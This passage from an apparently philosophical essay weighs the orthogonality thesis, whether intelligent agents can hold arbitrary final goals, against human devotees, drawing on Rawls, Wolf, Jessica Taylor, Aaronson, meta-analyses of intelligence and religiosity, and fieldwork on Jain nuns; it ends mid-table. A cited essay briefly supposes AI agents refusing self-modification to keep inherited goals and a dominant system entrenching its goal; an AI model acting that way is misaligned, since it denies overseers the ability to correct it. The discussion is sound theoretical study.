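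Other critics appeal to more ordinary people. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, mentions malice, hatred, despair and apathy as motives that seem to count against the doctrine. Michael Stocker thinks that someone in a foul mood may want to destroy something precisely because it is precious. Anscombe had considered the extreme case of Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good". She asked what could be good about evil, and suggested that Satan might answer that defiance keeps his will free.

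Whoever is right about Satan, a passing mood is weak evidence about lifelong devotion. A man in a rage may smash a violin and see nothing good in it, but rage alone will not keep him smashing violins for forty years. Hatred can last that long, but people who hate for decades usually think that someone deserves it. These examples show at most that people can act for a while without seeing any good in what they do.

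### Rawls on skill and on single ends

Many devotees could cite getting better at what they do as one good in it. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle, that people tend to prefer activities that use more of their abilities, would explain why they value this. He describes chains of activities in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some new ones. People tend to move up a chain until the strain of learning outweighs the extra pleasure, or until going further would take time from something they like better. That is why few people turn tying their shoelaces into an elaborate ritual, though a prisoner with time to fill might.

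A devotee who has given up most other pursuits is in something like the prisoner's position and can go further up a single chain than people with other things to do. Rawls observes that religious devotions, practical work and even games tend to grow more intricate "almost without end". A scribe who began by copying words may come to care about the angle of the pen and the spacing of the letters, and find more in the work every year even though it looks as narrow as ever to a visitor. This suggests that if a devotee's practice becomes more elaborate over the decades, skill is probably part of what he values. If it stays just as simple, he must have another reason for continuing or be acting only out of habit.

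But the principle does not favour any particular activity. Rawls says it describes a tendency to move up whatever chain of activities a person has chosen. Somebody could, for example, develop great skill in sorting saucers of mud by colour and grain. So the principle is more about how people pursue an end than which ends they can have. Rawls also suggests that natural selection gave people this tendency, but that would not be a reason to expect it in a mind with a different origin.

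He is much less friendly to a life with only one ultimate aim. In section 83 he distinguishes an inclusive end, which brings many aims together in one plan, from a dominant end, which takes absolute precedence over everything else. His example is Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, whose dominant end was to serve God and so save his soul. Loyola held that this was the only reason to prefer health to sickness, riches to poverty or a long life to a short one, and that a person should otherwise be as evenly balanced between them as a pair of scales.

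Rawls understands the appeal of making everything else a means to one end, since every hard choice then becomes a problem of calculation. But he thinks that human good has many parts, so such a life strikes him "as irrational, or more likely as mad". In the same sentence he concedes that putting one end above all others does not, strictly speaking, violate the principles of rational choice, or at least not the "counting principles", which include taking the most effective means. Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires no more than following such principles, and Rawls gives no evidence that people with a dominant end are worse at planning.

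Loyola's dominant end was broad enough to take him to university in Paris and then to the head of an order with schools and overseas missions. Rawls notes that the instruction to serve God leaves much open wherever God's intentions are unclear, so a believer still has to weigh competing considerations. A dominant end also doesn't have to fill every hour. Aquinas, who thought that the vision of God was the last end of all human effort, allowed play and amusement as long as they did not interfere with it. An observer who saw only a person's timetable could therefore miss a dominant end, or mistake a busy schedule for one.

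A religious end of this kind also differs from a paperclip-maker's because a person can have enough of it. In Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a critic of Rawls describes salvation as exactly sufficient, so wanting more of it makes no sense. The critic doesn't consider this uncompromising mentality irrational in itself, and thinks saints can be as rational as other people.

### Wolf and Charles Taylor on what is worth doing

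In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf returns to Richard Taylor's Sisyphus, whom the gods have made to love rolling his stone. She agrees that this love makes him happier but denies that it gives his life meaning. She argues that a meaningful life requires loving something worth loving and engaging with it in some positive way, and that rolling a stone is not worth loving. Her other examples include a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centers on her pet goldfish.

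Wolf's claim is mostly about worth, but she also makes one about psychology. She thinks that to find an activity fulfilling, a person has to see it as good in some way that doesn't depend on liking it. So on her view, the gods' substance must have done more to Sisyphus than give him a new desire. She suggests that it may have deluded him into seeing something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or dulled his intelligence and imagination until he stopped noticing its futility.

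If those were the only possibilities, they would be a serious problem for the claim that a strange goal makes an agent no harder to build or run, because either way Wolf's Sisyphus would have the sort of blind spot that Arbital says would refute it. But Sisyphus could also fully understand that nothing will come of the stone and still want to roll it. Wolf could reply that Sisyphus would not then be fulfilled. That may be true, but he would still be pushing the stone, and an agent that never feels fulfilled can plan as well as one that does.

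In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor contrasts weak evaluation, in which something counts as good just because a person wants it, with strong evaluation, in which people also judge the worth of their desires. Someone choosing between two cakes need only ask which he would enjoy more, but someone tempted to abandon a friend in trouble may also think the temptation is cowardly, however strong it is. Taylor regards the capacity for strong evaluation as essential to being a human agent.

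Taylor also denies that people can make something important by deciding that it is. In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991) he considers someone who claims that the most significant thing a person can do is wiggle his toes in warm mud. Taylor thinks nobody could understand this claim without a special explanation. The man might explain that mud puts people in touch with the spirit of the world, but then others could ask whether that is true.

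Taylor is probably right that most people judge their own desires in this way, but they may not judge all of them. A man might condemn his own greed and admire other people's courage, yet give no reason for spending his days counting except that he feels like it. He would be capable of strong evaluation but would not apply it to the main activity of his life. He would be good evidence that a human being can have an arbitrary end, unless he was just bad at explaining himself.

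### A claim about people and a claim about ends

These philosophers make two claims that are easy to confuse. The psychological claim is that people cannot devote themselves to something unless they see some good in it. The normative claim is that an end with nothing good about it is defective, so anyone who pursues it is making a mistake or wasting their life.

If the psychological claim is true, no human being has ever had an end like the sand-counter's, so devotees are no evidence for the orthogonality thesis, on which an intelligent agent can have an arbitrary final goal. If people also need to see some good in their work to plan it competently for decades, that would raise a doubt about the no-extra-cost claim. How far this doubt extends beyond human beings depends on why people have this need. Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, notes that philosophers disagree about the status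 of the guise of the good. Some think it follows from the very concept of agency, some treat it as a metaphysical thesis, and others take it to be an ingrained fact about human beings.

If it is a fact about human nature that people devote themselves only to what they see as good, that fact describes how one species came to be, and a machine need not share this trait, just as it need not share our thirst. Oderberg's account is metaphysical but leads to a similar result. He defines the good of a living thing as fulfilling the tendencies of its nature, so growth is good for a plant, and knowledge and friendship are good for a person. A creature with a different nature would have different goods, and because his definition covers only living things, it does not settle what would be good for a machine.

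If it is a conceptual truth that agents pursue only what they see as good, it applies to machines too, but it does not restrict what anyone could build. On the formal reading, a machine that sets out to make paperclips already counts as seeing them as good. On the stricter reading, a machine that saw nothing plausibly good in paperclips would not be an agent, and its movements would not be actions, but it could still order wire and make paperclips.

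Lenman offers a plausible explanation of why people differ from such a machine. He imagines a creature that wants only to keep eating plankton, and he doubts that it would ever form the concept of a reason. He thinks humans have that concept because they have many desires in stable patterns. A man who wants to turn on the radio may also want pleasure later, and want to avoid becoming joyless and disliked. Devotees keep many of these other desires, even if they act on few of them, so they can draw on them when someone asks why they live as they do. A mind with only one goal might be unable to answer that question and have no use for an answer.

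The normative claim does not by itself threaten the orthogonality thesis. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper defends a version of the claim while accepting that particular people might ultimately want to howl at the moon or count blades of grass. Another example, drawn from the life of the industrialist Howard Hughes, is lying unwashed in a hotel bed with codeine and old Hollywood films while well-paid employees manage a financial empire. Piper argues that wanting such things does not "excuse them from rational scrutiny". Bostrom could agree and add that making paperclips forever is a worthless way for a machine to spend its time. To turn the normative claim into an objection, one would have to show that minds tend to recognize worthless ends and give them up as they become more intelligent.

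## The view that greater intelligence changes what one wants

Several writers argue that minds change their goals as they become more intelligent, but they disagree about what the new goals will be. Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI theory, thinks only that goals will change. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that minds will come to want intelligence itself. Moral realists, who hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, often expect minds to come to want those things. If any of these views is right, very capable people should rarely spend their lives on one arbitrary goal.

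### Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects both Bostrom's thesis and the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality. Diagonality is the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks more intelligent minds tend to want different things from less intelligent ones, but need not all end up wanting the same thing.

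Jessica Taylor's argument that applies most easily to people concerns the categories they use to describe what they want. Suppose a man devotes his life to collecting one specimen of every species of beetle. He then learns enough biology to see that experts define species in different ways, and that on some definitions half his cabinets hold duplicates. His original wish doesn't settle whether he should adopt a newer definition, keep to the catalogue he started with, or lose interest. Taylor expects something like this to happen to any mind that comes to understand the world better, because minds state their goals in terms of what they think exists. She suggests that paperclips matter most to a mind of roughly human intelligence and would seem a less and less natural category to a greater one. She also says she would drop the argument if someone found a satisfactory way to translate old goals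 into new terms.

But the collector could be an expert in modern taxonomy and still fill his cabinets by the list he had as a boy. So the argument shows only that a change of ends is likely. It applies more strongly to ends that depend on a theory of the world than to simpler ones, such as Roman Opałka's project of painting the whole numbers in order, because nothing mathematicians have learned since he began in 1965 has changed that order.

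She also argues from consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and can be kept paying forever. An intelligent agent has a reason to get rid of such circles, and a less intelligent one may not be able to find them. So the structure of an agent's preferences does depend on its intelligence, but consistency restricts structure much more than content. A man who ranks every park by how many blades of grass he can count there has perfectly consistent preferences. It also isn't clear that intelligent people always bother to be consistent. Bostrom points out that someone who doesn't expect to meet a cunning bookmaker loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and saves some effort. The same seems true of incoherent preferences.

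Jessica Taylor models a mind with limited powers using logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some of these statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so proof doesn't determine the probabilities they end up with. But the betting keeps adjusting those probabilities to fit everything else the algorithm accepts. If wants behaved like this, they would keep changing as a mind thought more, and two minds could still end up wanting different things.

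Jessica Taylor also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same actions. For example, two women are deciding whether to get up at night to pray. The first thinks there is a 10% chance that God hears her, and she values being heard at 100. The second thinks the chance is 20% and values being heard at 50. The expected value is 10 for both, so both will get up if they value the lost sleep at less than 10 and stay in bed if they value it at more. An observer couldn't tell from their behavior whose faith was stronger or who cared more about being heard. Taylor gives a general method for changing an agent's probabilities and then adjusting its values so that it acts just as before. Since hardly anyone thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, she doubts that values are.

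She considers this weaker than the argument from consistency, and it does seem weak for people, because we could tell the two women apart by changing what they know. If both became certain that God was listening, the first would give up as much as 100 to be heard and the second no more than 50. Many combinations of belief and desire may explain what a person does at one moment, but fewer fit a whole life in which circumstances and beliefs change.

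Reflection can also lead people to treat alike things they used to treat differently. For example, someone may think that a perfect copy of a person would be someone else because it had different atoms, then change their mind after deciding that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. Jessica Taylor says that conclusions like this are more common among people who have thought more about the issues. That may be so, but people who find such puzzles silly stop thinking about them early, so those who continue are not a fair sample of reflective people.

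Finally, she doubts that human beings have values of the kind Bostrom's graph requires. People pick up many of their aims through language and argument. They may say that they help others for its own sake, and later that they do it for themselves, though their behavior has barely changed. If no part of a human mind stays fixed while the rest learns, a devotee can't be placed on the graph, and human lives aren't evidence for or against Bostrom's thesis. This conclusion seems too strong, because even if what people say about their motives is unreliable, one can still find out what they refuse to give up in exchange for other things.

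### The argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts most of this and adds that competition favors some goals over others. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to keep wanting them after discovering that the goal was an accident of its training, and to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that simply wants to become more capable has less of this burden and should win in the long run. Following the philosopher Nick Land, the essay concludes that the means that help with everything else eventually become ends, chiefly intelligence. It does not expect the winners to be kind to humans.

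The essay claims that "when cognition scales, goals generalize." Its human evidence is that people no longer do what natural selection favored. They use birth control, build monasteries, study abstract mathematics and ruin their lives over chess. An instinct to explore the next valley has become a project to map the cosmic background radiation.

These examples show that intelligent creatures can end up with goals far from the ones evolution gave them. They are much weaker evidence that goals drift towards keeping options open and becoming more capable. A monk who gives up property, children and the freedom to go where he likes has given up about as many options as a person can. The chess player who loses his job and marriage to the game uses his intelligence to pursue a narrow goal, but doesn't use it to correct that goal. If the essay's prediction were a good guide to people, we would expect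 him to notice that general competence was worth more to him than playing more chess.

The essay lists five findings that would count against its view. Three are mainly about machines: that AI models keep their training goals as their understanding changes, that systems that can modify themselves protect the goals they inherited, and that one dominant system fixes a thin goal in place before competition can act on it. The fourth is that agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence. The fifth is that reflection does not usually unsettle parochial goals. Devotees are most directly relevant to this last finding, and what they show about it depends on how long their commitments last.

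Institutions offer a little evidence on the fourth. Monks still live by the Rule that Benedict wrote in the sixth century, long after the end of the Ostrogothic kingdom where he wrote it. But monasteries have survived by recruiting and by changing how they support themselves, from farming to brewing to guest houses, so their success is partly due to flexibility. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about ants, which have done extremely well because they suit their surroundings, not because they are clever. The essay's author answers that ants are not competing with humans to control the future.

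One common reply is that the essay argues against a claim that isn't part of the thesis. Arbital presents the thesis as a claim about which minds someone could design. Competition favours some goals over others, but a designer who understood intelligence well, working where there were no competitors, might still be able to build a mind that wanted paperclips. This reply defends the possibility claim, which the essay grants anyway. It probably also defends the no-extra-cost claim, if that claim is about how hard an agent is to design and not about how it would fare against rivals. It does not defend the stability claim, because the essay gives reasons to doubt that an agent would keep its goal as Gandhi keeps his.

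Bostrom himself describes agents who would change their final goals on purpose. One might do so to win other people's trust, for example by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. Another might do so because it already wants to be motivated by compassion. A young man who enters a monastery to become more compassionate could acquire new final goals in this way without becoming more intelligent. So when what someone wants changes, even after years of study, greater understanding is not always the cause.

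### Whether better minds see what is good

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses education to argue that intelligence and goals are not independent in practice. If they were, he says, education could not make people morally better. It would only make them more effective at getting what they already wanted, and we would have to prefer that people with bad values stayed ignorant. Aaronson thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and he credits it with widening human sympathy and helping to end slavery. He therefore rejects the practical form of the orthogonality thesis and accepts at most what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", that intelligence and goals are largely but not completely independent.

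He accepts that some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. Heroin is a fair example, since it changes what a person wants after their intelligence has developed, much as the gods' substance changes Sisyphus.

Education is not the same as intelligence, however, because teachers pass on values along with facts. A school that taught contempt for foreigners might make its pupils both cleverer and crueller. Educated people who turned against slavery may have reasoned their way to that view or learned it from the people around them. To separate these explanations, one would need to know whether people who got better at reasoning without humane teachers also became more humane.

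Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. The Nazis had professors, but he describes most of them as resentful mediocrities, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. The Allies had Einstein's generation of refugees, along with Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper, and he thinks the more moral side won partly because it attracted more thoughtful people. This is a weak test, because many of those scientists fled the Nazi persecution of Jews and would have had to leave whatever their intelligence had taught them about morality. Aaronson also chose the names himself, as Armstrong did to support the opposite conclusion. Aaronson discounts the philosopher Martin Heidegger as the sort of thinker he would have expected to become a Nazi.

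Some moral realists think that moral truths motivate anyone who fully grasps them, so a person could not completely understand why cruelty is wrong and remain indifferent to it. If greater intelligence eventually brings that understanding, it should also improve people's aims. Bostrom replies that his thesis could survive even if such truths exist. An agent might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them, or it might have a standing desire strong enough to override the motive they provide.

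Planning well among human beings may require understanding their morals, but it doesn't require sharing them. A swindler has to know what his victims consider honest and how they will react, but he need not agree with them, just as an atheist can predict when Catholics will go to Mass. A defender of the argument would have to claim that the swindler doesn't fully understand honesty, and the only sign of this may be that he isn't honest. If so, "full understanding" already includes the motive to be honest, and it is no longer obvious that intelligence as Bostrom defines it leads to such understanding.

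### Separate traditions that praise renunciation

Another argument for convergence starts from monks and nuns. Hindus, Buddhists, Jains and Christians all have long traditions of giving up property, sex and family, and all have counted some of the people who did so among the wisest who ever lived. If thoughtful people in separate civilisations independently concluded that they should give these things up, perhaps careful thought leads to that conclusion. That would also explain why renunciation appears on Bostrom's list of values that people associate with wisdom.

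The traditions had more contact with one another than this suggests. Buddhists, Jains and many Hindu renouncers came from the same part of northern India in roughly the same centuries, and they argued with one another. Alexander's army met Indian ascetics in the 320s BC, and Greek authors wrote about them admiringly for centuries. Medieval Christians venerated a Saint Josaphat whose legend is a reworked life of the Buddha that reached Europe through Arabic and Georgian versions. This doesn't prove that Christian monks got the idea from India, but there were certainly fewer independent discoveries than there are traditions, so the traditions' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the idea independently.

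Contact between cultures cannot explain all the similarities in ascetic practice. Aztec priests fasted, practised celibacy and drew their own blood with thorns long before anyone from Europe or Asia could have taught them to. But people can arrive at the same practice while wanting different things from it. Aztec priests fasted largely to repay and sustain their gods, while Buddhist monks forgo supper for other reasons.

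Shared human psychology could also produce such agreement. Heylighen traces values to what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, inner signals that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it can be poisoned. Humans inherit much the same signals, so people everywhere find that hunger, lust and envy return soon after they satisfy them. It would not be surprising if many of them decided to try wanting less. That would be a discovery about how to live with a human nervous system, so it would be of no use to a mind without cravings.

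The argument also leaves out learned traditions that discouraged renunciation. Rabbinic Judaism and Confucianism both prize scholarship and generally expect scholars to marry and have children. Confucian critics attacked Buddhist monks for deserting their parents. Martin Luther, a monk and professor of theology, came to reject monastic vows and married a former nun. A list of wise renouncers cannot show that intelligence leads to renunciation. That would require evidence that more intelligent people within a society are more drawn to it than others.

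### Whether devotees are capable

Some devotees are certainly capable. In the Gelug school of Tibetan Buddhism, monks working toward the geshe degree usually spend fifteen years or more studying logic, the theory of knowledge, metaphysics and monastic law. Georges Dreyfus, the first Westerner to earn the degree, describes the training in *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping* (2003). The monks memorise long texts and then debate them for hours. A challenger tries to drive a defender into contradiction, and the defender may give only a few set replies, such as accepting a conclusion or denying that it follows.

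A monk who debates well has a good memory and quickly sees what follows from a claim. He is also used to hearing objections to his views, which would be hard to bear for someone whose devotion depended on avoiding questions. But he may debate the nature of emptiness for twenty years without ever debating whether he should be a monk. Only a minority of monks in the great Gelug monasteries have followed the full curriculum, so the geshes, who complete it, show that a devotee can be like this but not that most are.

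Jesuits provide better evidence of competence outside the devotion. Christopher Clavius worked on the Gregorian calendar, which most of the world still uses, and wrote mathematics textbooks that schools used across Europe. Girolamo Saccheri, while trying to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, derived several theorems that mathematicians now recognise as part of non-Euclidean geometry. These men clearly did not organise their lives around God because they lacked the intelligence to think of other goals. However, they are famous members of an order that ran many of the best schools in Europe and could recruit from them.

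The Nun Study, which the epidemiologist David Snowdon began in the United States to investigate ageing and Alzheimer's disease, covers more ordinary devotees. Many of the nuns had written short autobiographies before taking their vows, at an average age of about 22. In *Linguistic Ability in Early Life and Cognitive Function and Alzheimer's Disease in Late Life*, Snowdon and colleagues (1996) scored 93 of these for idea density, the number of distinct ideas per ten words. Nuns whose autobiographies had higher idea density tended to do better on tests of memory and thinking about six decades later.

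Some of the young women wrote complicated, closely packed sentences and others wrote very plain ones, but all of them took the same vows and lived under the same rule for most of their lives. So people with quite different verbal abilities could make the same commitment. However, idea density is not an intelligence test, and the study did not compare the nuns with women of the same age who stayed outside the convent, so it cannot show whether abler women were more or less likely to enter.

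### How well ability predicts aims

To find that out, researchers have to test large numbers of people who were not chosen for their devotion. They usually report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship.

Suppose that the correlation between ability and some trait is −0.2 and that scores on both follow a bell curve. People two standard deviations above average in ability, who are ahead of about 98% of the population, would on average score 0.4 standard deviations below the mean on the trait (2 × −0.2). Their scores would still vary almost as much as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. The general average would be 0.4 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.41, of the group's standard deviations above the group's own average. About 34% of the group would score higher than that, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.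 Knowing that someone is exceptionally able therefore changes the odds, but a guess about what that person wants would often be wrong.

Devotees are far above average on a trait, and a weak correlation matters more at the extremes. In the same example, about 23 in every 1,000 people in the whole population score more than two standard deviations above average on the trait. Only about 7 in 1,000 do in the very able group, compared with about 51 in 1,000 among people equally far below average in ability. If the bell curves hold that far out, a correlation that hardly distinguishes ordinary people could make extreme devotion seven times as common in one group as in the other, though it would still occur in both.

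Psychologists have studied the relationship between intelligence and religiosity for almost a century. *The Relation Between Intelligence and Religiosity* (Zuckerman, Silberman and Hall, 2013) combined 63 studies and reported an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and religious belief among students and the general population. Zuckerman and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with 83 studies and got between −0.20 and −0.23. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) pooled 105 samples with 201,457 people. Its overall correlation was weaker, at −0.14, partly because it included schoolchildren, for whom the correlation was only −0.04.

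The newest analysis, *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026), covers 126 samples from studies conducted between 1928 and 2024. The correlation between intelligence and religiosity was again −0.14. One method of correcting for unpublished studies reduced this to −0.08, though others put it at −0.16 or −0.17. The correlation was −0.195 in the 11 samples with the fullest tests of ability and −0.12 in samples that used a single test, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Results also varied a great deal between samples.

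Part of the variation comes from whom the researchers tested. Universities select for ability, so students differ less in ability than the public does, which shrinks its correlation with anything else even if the underlying relationship is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. If *u* is the standard deviation of ability in the wider population divided by the standard deviation in the sample, the corrected correlation is *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). In their 2022 analysis, Dürlinger and Pietschnig found a correlation of −0.13 for college students and assumed a *u* of 1 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.5. The correction raised the figure to −0.20, close to the −0.18 they found for the general population. Similarly, if a monastery admitted novices by examination, a researcher who tested only the monks might find that ability made no difference to their devotion, even if it had a large effect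 on who applied.

Education could also distort the results. People who stay longer at school score higher on ability tests, and they may also pick up a secular outlook from their teachers and friends. Ability and religiosity would then be correlated even if ability had no effect on belief. Dürlinger and Pietschnig tested this by leaving out the college samples and holding education constant statistically. The correlation barely changed, from −0.17 to −0.15. When they held intelligence constant instead, the small correlation between education and religiosity almost disappeared. However, an earlier analysis by Webster and Duffy (2016) had given education a larger role. Level of schooling is also a crude measure, since two people can spend sixteen years in school and learn very different things. A preference for analytic over intuitive thinking explained more of the correlation, which fell from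 −0.17 to −0.09 when that preference was held constant.

Even so, these studies mostly measure what people believe, and whether God exists is a question of fact. If an able person stops believing in God and therefore stops praying, Hume could say that reason corrected a belief and that a desire which depended on it lapsed. Jessica Taylor could reply that this is what she means by entanglement, because a believer's love of God would not be the same love without the belief. What people do may be closer to what they want, and behaviour is more weakly correlated with ability than belief is. In the 2026 analysis, ability had a correlation of −0.08 with religious behaviour and −0.15 with belief, though this difference too could be due to chance. In a survey of young Americans that began in 1997, the correlation between ability and praying more than once a day was −0.003.

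Dürlinger and Pietschnig mention conformity as one possible cause of the negative correlation. If abler people are less inclined to adopt the views of those around them, they will tend to be less religious than others in a religious society, but they might be more religious than others in an officially atheist one. Intelligence would then make people more independent without leading them towards any particular end. Most of the samples come from Western countries, especially the United States, so they can't show whether this explanation is right. But they don't support the argument from renunciation, which implies that abler people should, if anything, be more religious.

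Correlations between intelligence and other traits are of a similar size. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim et al., 2022) combined data on 162,636 people. Of the five broad traits that psychologists use most, openness (which includes curiosity and a taste for art and ideas) correlated most strongly with intelligence, followed by neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) analysed studies of psychopathy, a mixture of callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation to each result.

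| Trait | Correlation with ability | Share of people two standard deviations above average in ability who would exceed the general average on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (Anglim and colleagues) | 0.20 | 66% |
| Psychopathy (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues) | −0.07 | 44% |
| Neuroticism (Anglim and colleagues) | −0.09 | 43% |
| Religiosity (Dürlinger and Pietschnig) | −0.14 | 39% |

The figure for psychopathy is the most relevant to the moral realists' argument. If intelligence helped people understand moral truths, and understanding those truths made people care about them, very intelligent people should be much less callous than others, but they seem to be only slightly less callous. A realist can reply that the human range of intelligence is too narrow to show the effect, or that even the most intelligent people haven't understood enough. Either reply might be true, but then the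 evidence for the realists' view can't come from human beings.

A correlation equals the cosine of the angle between two variables drawn as arrows, so these correlations can also be expressed as angles. The 0.20 for openness is 78 degrees, and the −0.14 for religiosity is 98. Jessica Taylor guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, which would be a correlation of 0.999 and makes them almost diagonal, though she adds that it is unclear what question she is answering. Her guess was not about differences between people. Among people the angle is close to a right angle, so Aaronson could fairly call it pretty large.

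Interests in kinds of work are closer to aims than openness and neuroticism are, and their link with intelligence is a little clearer. Pässler, Beinicke and Hell (2015), in *Interests and Intelligence*, combined studies of ability and vocational interests and found that abler people tended to be more interested in investigative work such as science. Intelligence may change what people want, or curious children may read more and so score better on the tests.

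As part of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13 (*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, 2014). By about age 50, the participants had published 85 books and obtained 681 patents between them, but they wanted different lives. On average, the men gave more weight to full-time careers and high pay, and the women to part-time work and time with family and friends. A general difference in ability is an unlikely explanation, since everyone had been in the top 1%. The study has no comparison group of average ability, so it can't show whether the group as a whole wanted different things from other people.

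Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 gifted adolescents for 25 years. Those whose verbal scores were high relative to their mathematical scores were more likely to write books, and those with the opposite pattern were more likely to take out patents. People often come to want to do what they are good at, as Rawls's Aristotelian Principle would suggest. Abilities can shape people's ends in this way without helping them judge which ends are worth having.

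## What monks, nuns and ascetics say they live for

To learn what a particular nun wants, researchers have to ask her rather than rely on correlations across thousands of people, and preferably live near her long enough to see whether her answer fits what she does. Anthropologists have done this with renouncers, people who give up family, property and ordinary work for a religious end. Their findings bear mainly on step 2 of the argument from devotees, the claim that devotees want their narrow end for its own sake.

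### Telling a means from a part

We can't tell from a monk's timetable why he fasts, but we can ask what he would do if he came to believe that fasting no longer served God. If he would stop, he fasts as a means of serving God. If he can't make sense of the question, because a life without fasting would not be the holy life he wants, fasting is part of what makes a life holy for him. If he understands the question and says he would carry on regardless, fasting is his final end, and he is the kind of example needed to argue that intelligence and goals are independent.

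In the *Conferences*, which he wrote in the 420s, John Cassian reports a conversation with an Egyptian hermit named Moses, who compared a monk to a farmer. A farmer clears the thorns from his field because he wants a crop. Moses thought that fasts, vigils and the reading of scripture were likewise means to an end. He warned that if a duty interrupts a monk's fast and he loses his temper over it, the anger does him more harm than the fast would have done him good. The warning suggests that some monks had begun to care about fasting for its own sake, and that Moses thought this a mistake.

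According to the traditional story, the Buddha starved himself before his awakening until he could feel his backbone through his belly. When he decided that starving was not bringing him closer to awakening, he ate a proper meal, and the ascetics who had been starving alongside him left in disgust.

Few renouncers face the question so directly. A devout nun may refuse to suppose that chastity could stop mattering, and it is easy for her to say that she would keep her vows whatever happened. Real situations that resemble the imaginary one provide better evidence, such as when a rule varies between similar communities or when people can get the benefits of the monastery somewhere else.

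### How Jain nuns live

Jainism is an Indian religion about as old as Buddhism but much stricter. Jains believe that every living thing has a soul, which would float to the top of the universe and stay there in omniscient bliss if karma did not hold it down. They believe karma is a kind of matter that sticks to the soul when a person acts from passion or harms other creatures, and that austerity removes it. Nuns and monks therefore sweep the ground before they sit, pull out their hair and travel everywhere on foot.

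Yet Jains also believe that nobody can reach liberation in the present age, as Symon (2026) notes in *Svatantratā (Freedom)*. This belief would give a nun a reason to stop if she hoped for release at the end of this life, but a nun who expects to be born again can work towards liberation in a later one. Nuns' persistence therefore does not by itself show that they value the austerities for themselves.

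The anthropologist Anne Vallely spent 13 months in the Rajasthani town of Ladnun among the Terapanth, a Jain order with a single leader. According to Treleaven's 2002 review of Vallely's *Guardians of the Transcendent*, the ascetics there believe that plants, water and fire have souls like their own. They will not cook, and they accept vegetables and water only after a layperson has boiled them. This makes sense if each nun's aim is that she herself should not kill. It would be odd if the aim were to reduce the number of deaths, because the layperson kills the vegetables anyway. If her aim is not to kill, refusing to cook is part of achieving it, rather than a means of achieving it later.

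Sherry Fohr interviewed Jain nuns across North India for a chapter in Flügel's *Studies in Jaina History and Culture* (2006). Many of them considered chastity their most important vow, though scholars usually say that non-violence is. A nun in the Shvetambara branch of Jainism may not touch a man or a boy, or hold an object while he is holding it. If only a male doctor is available to examine her, she does penance afterwards.

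The nuns described the ban on touching, which an outsider might take for a fixation, as a safeguard, and celibacy as part of the life it protects. A difference between the two main branches fits that explanation. Both insist on celibacy, but Fohr found that some renouncers in the other branch, the Digambaras, let people of the opposite sex touch their feet to receive a blessing. Fohr says that she was recording ideas and ideals more than facts, so her interviews are better evidence of what nuns think they ought to want than of what they want in difficult moments.

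Bowing is another practice that its practitioners would apparently give up if something else served their purpose better. A Jain nun must bow to monks, however young they are and however senior she is. Symon draws on fieldwork in Delhi and Jaipur by the sociologist Manisha Sethi, who met nuns campaigning for a rule based on seniority and ability instead of sex. Another nun told Sethi that the custom did not bother her, because bowing helped her cut away her karma and she was "happy with that". The campaigners wanted bowing to honour merit and this nun used it to remove karma, so none of them seems to have wanted to bow for its own sake.

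### Why they entered

In 1975 the researcher Boradiya published interviews with 100 nuns from various Jain sects. Boradiya classed 59 as spiritually motivated, 19 as inspired by a particular nun, 17 as looking for refuge, 11 as wanting religious knowledge and three as wanting to escape marriage. All the categories together add up to more than 170, so many of the nuns must have had at least two reasons.

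A much larger survey of the Terapanth order in 2001–03 produced a very different picture. It yielded 496 usable questionnaires from an order of about 785 people, and the researchers sorted the answers to two open questions about renunciation into these groups, leaving out a handful of unknowns:

| Reason for renouncing | Share | What the group included |
|---|---|---|
| Self-inspired | 34% | Answers giving no outside influence |
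| Psychological | 27% | A death in the family, illness, the sight of suffering |
| Inspired by a monk or nun | 20% | Personal influence of an ascetic |
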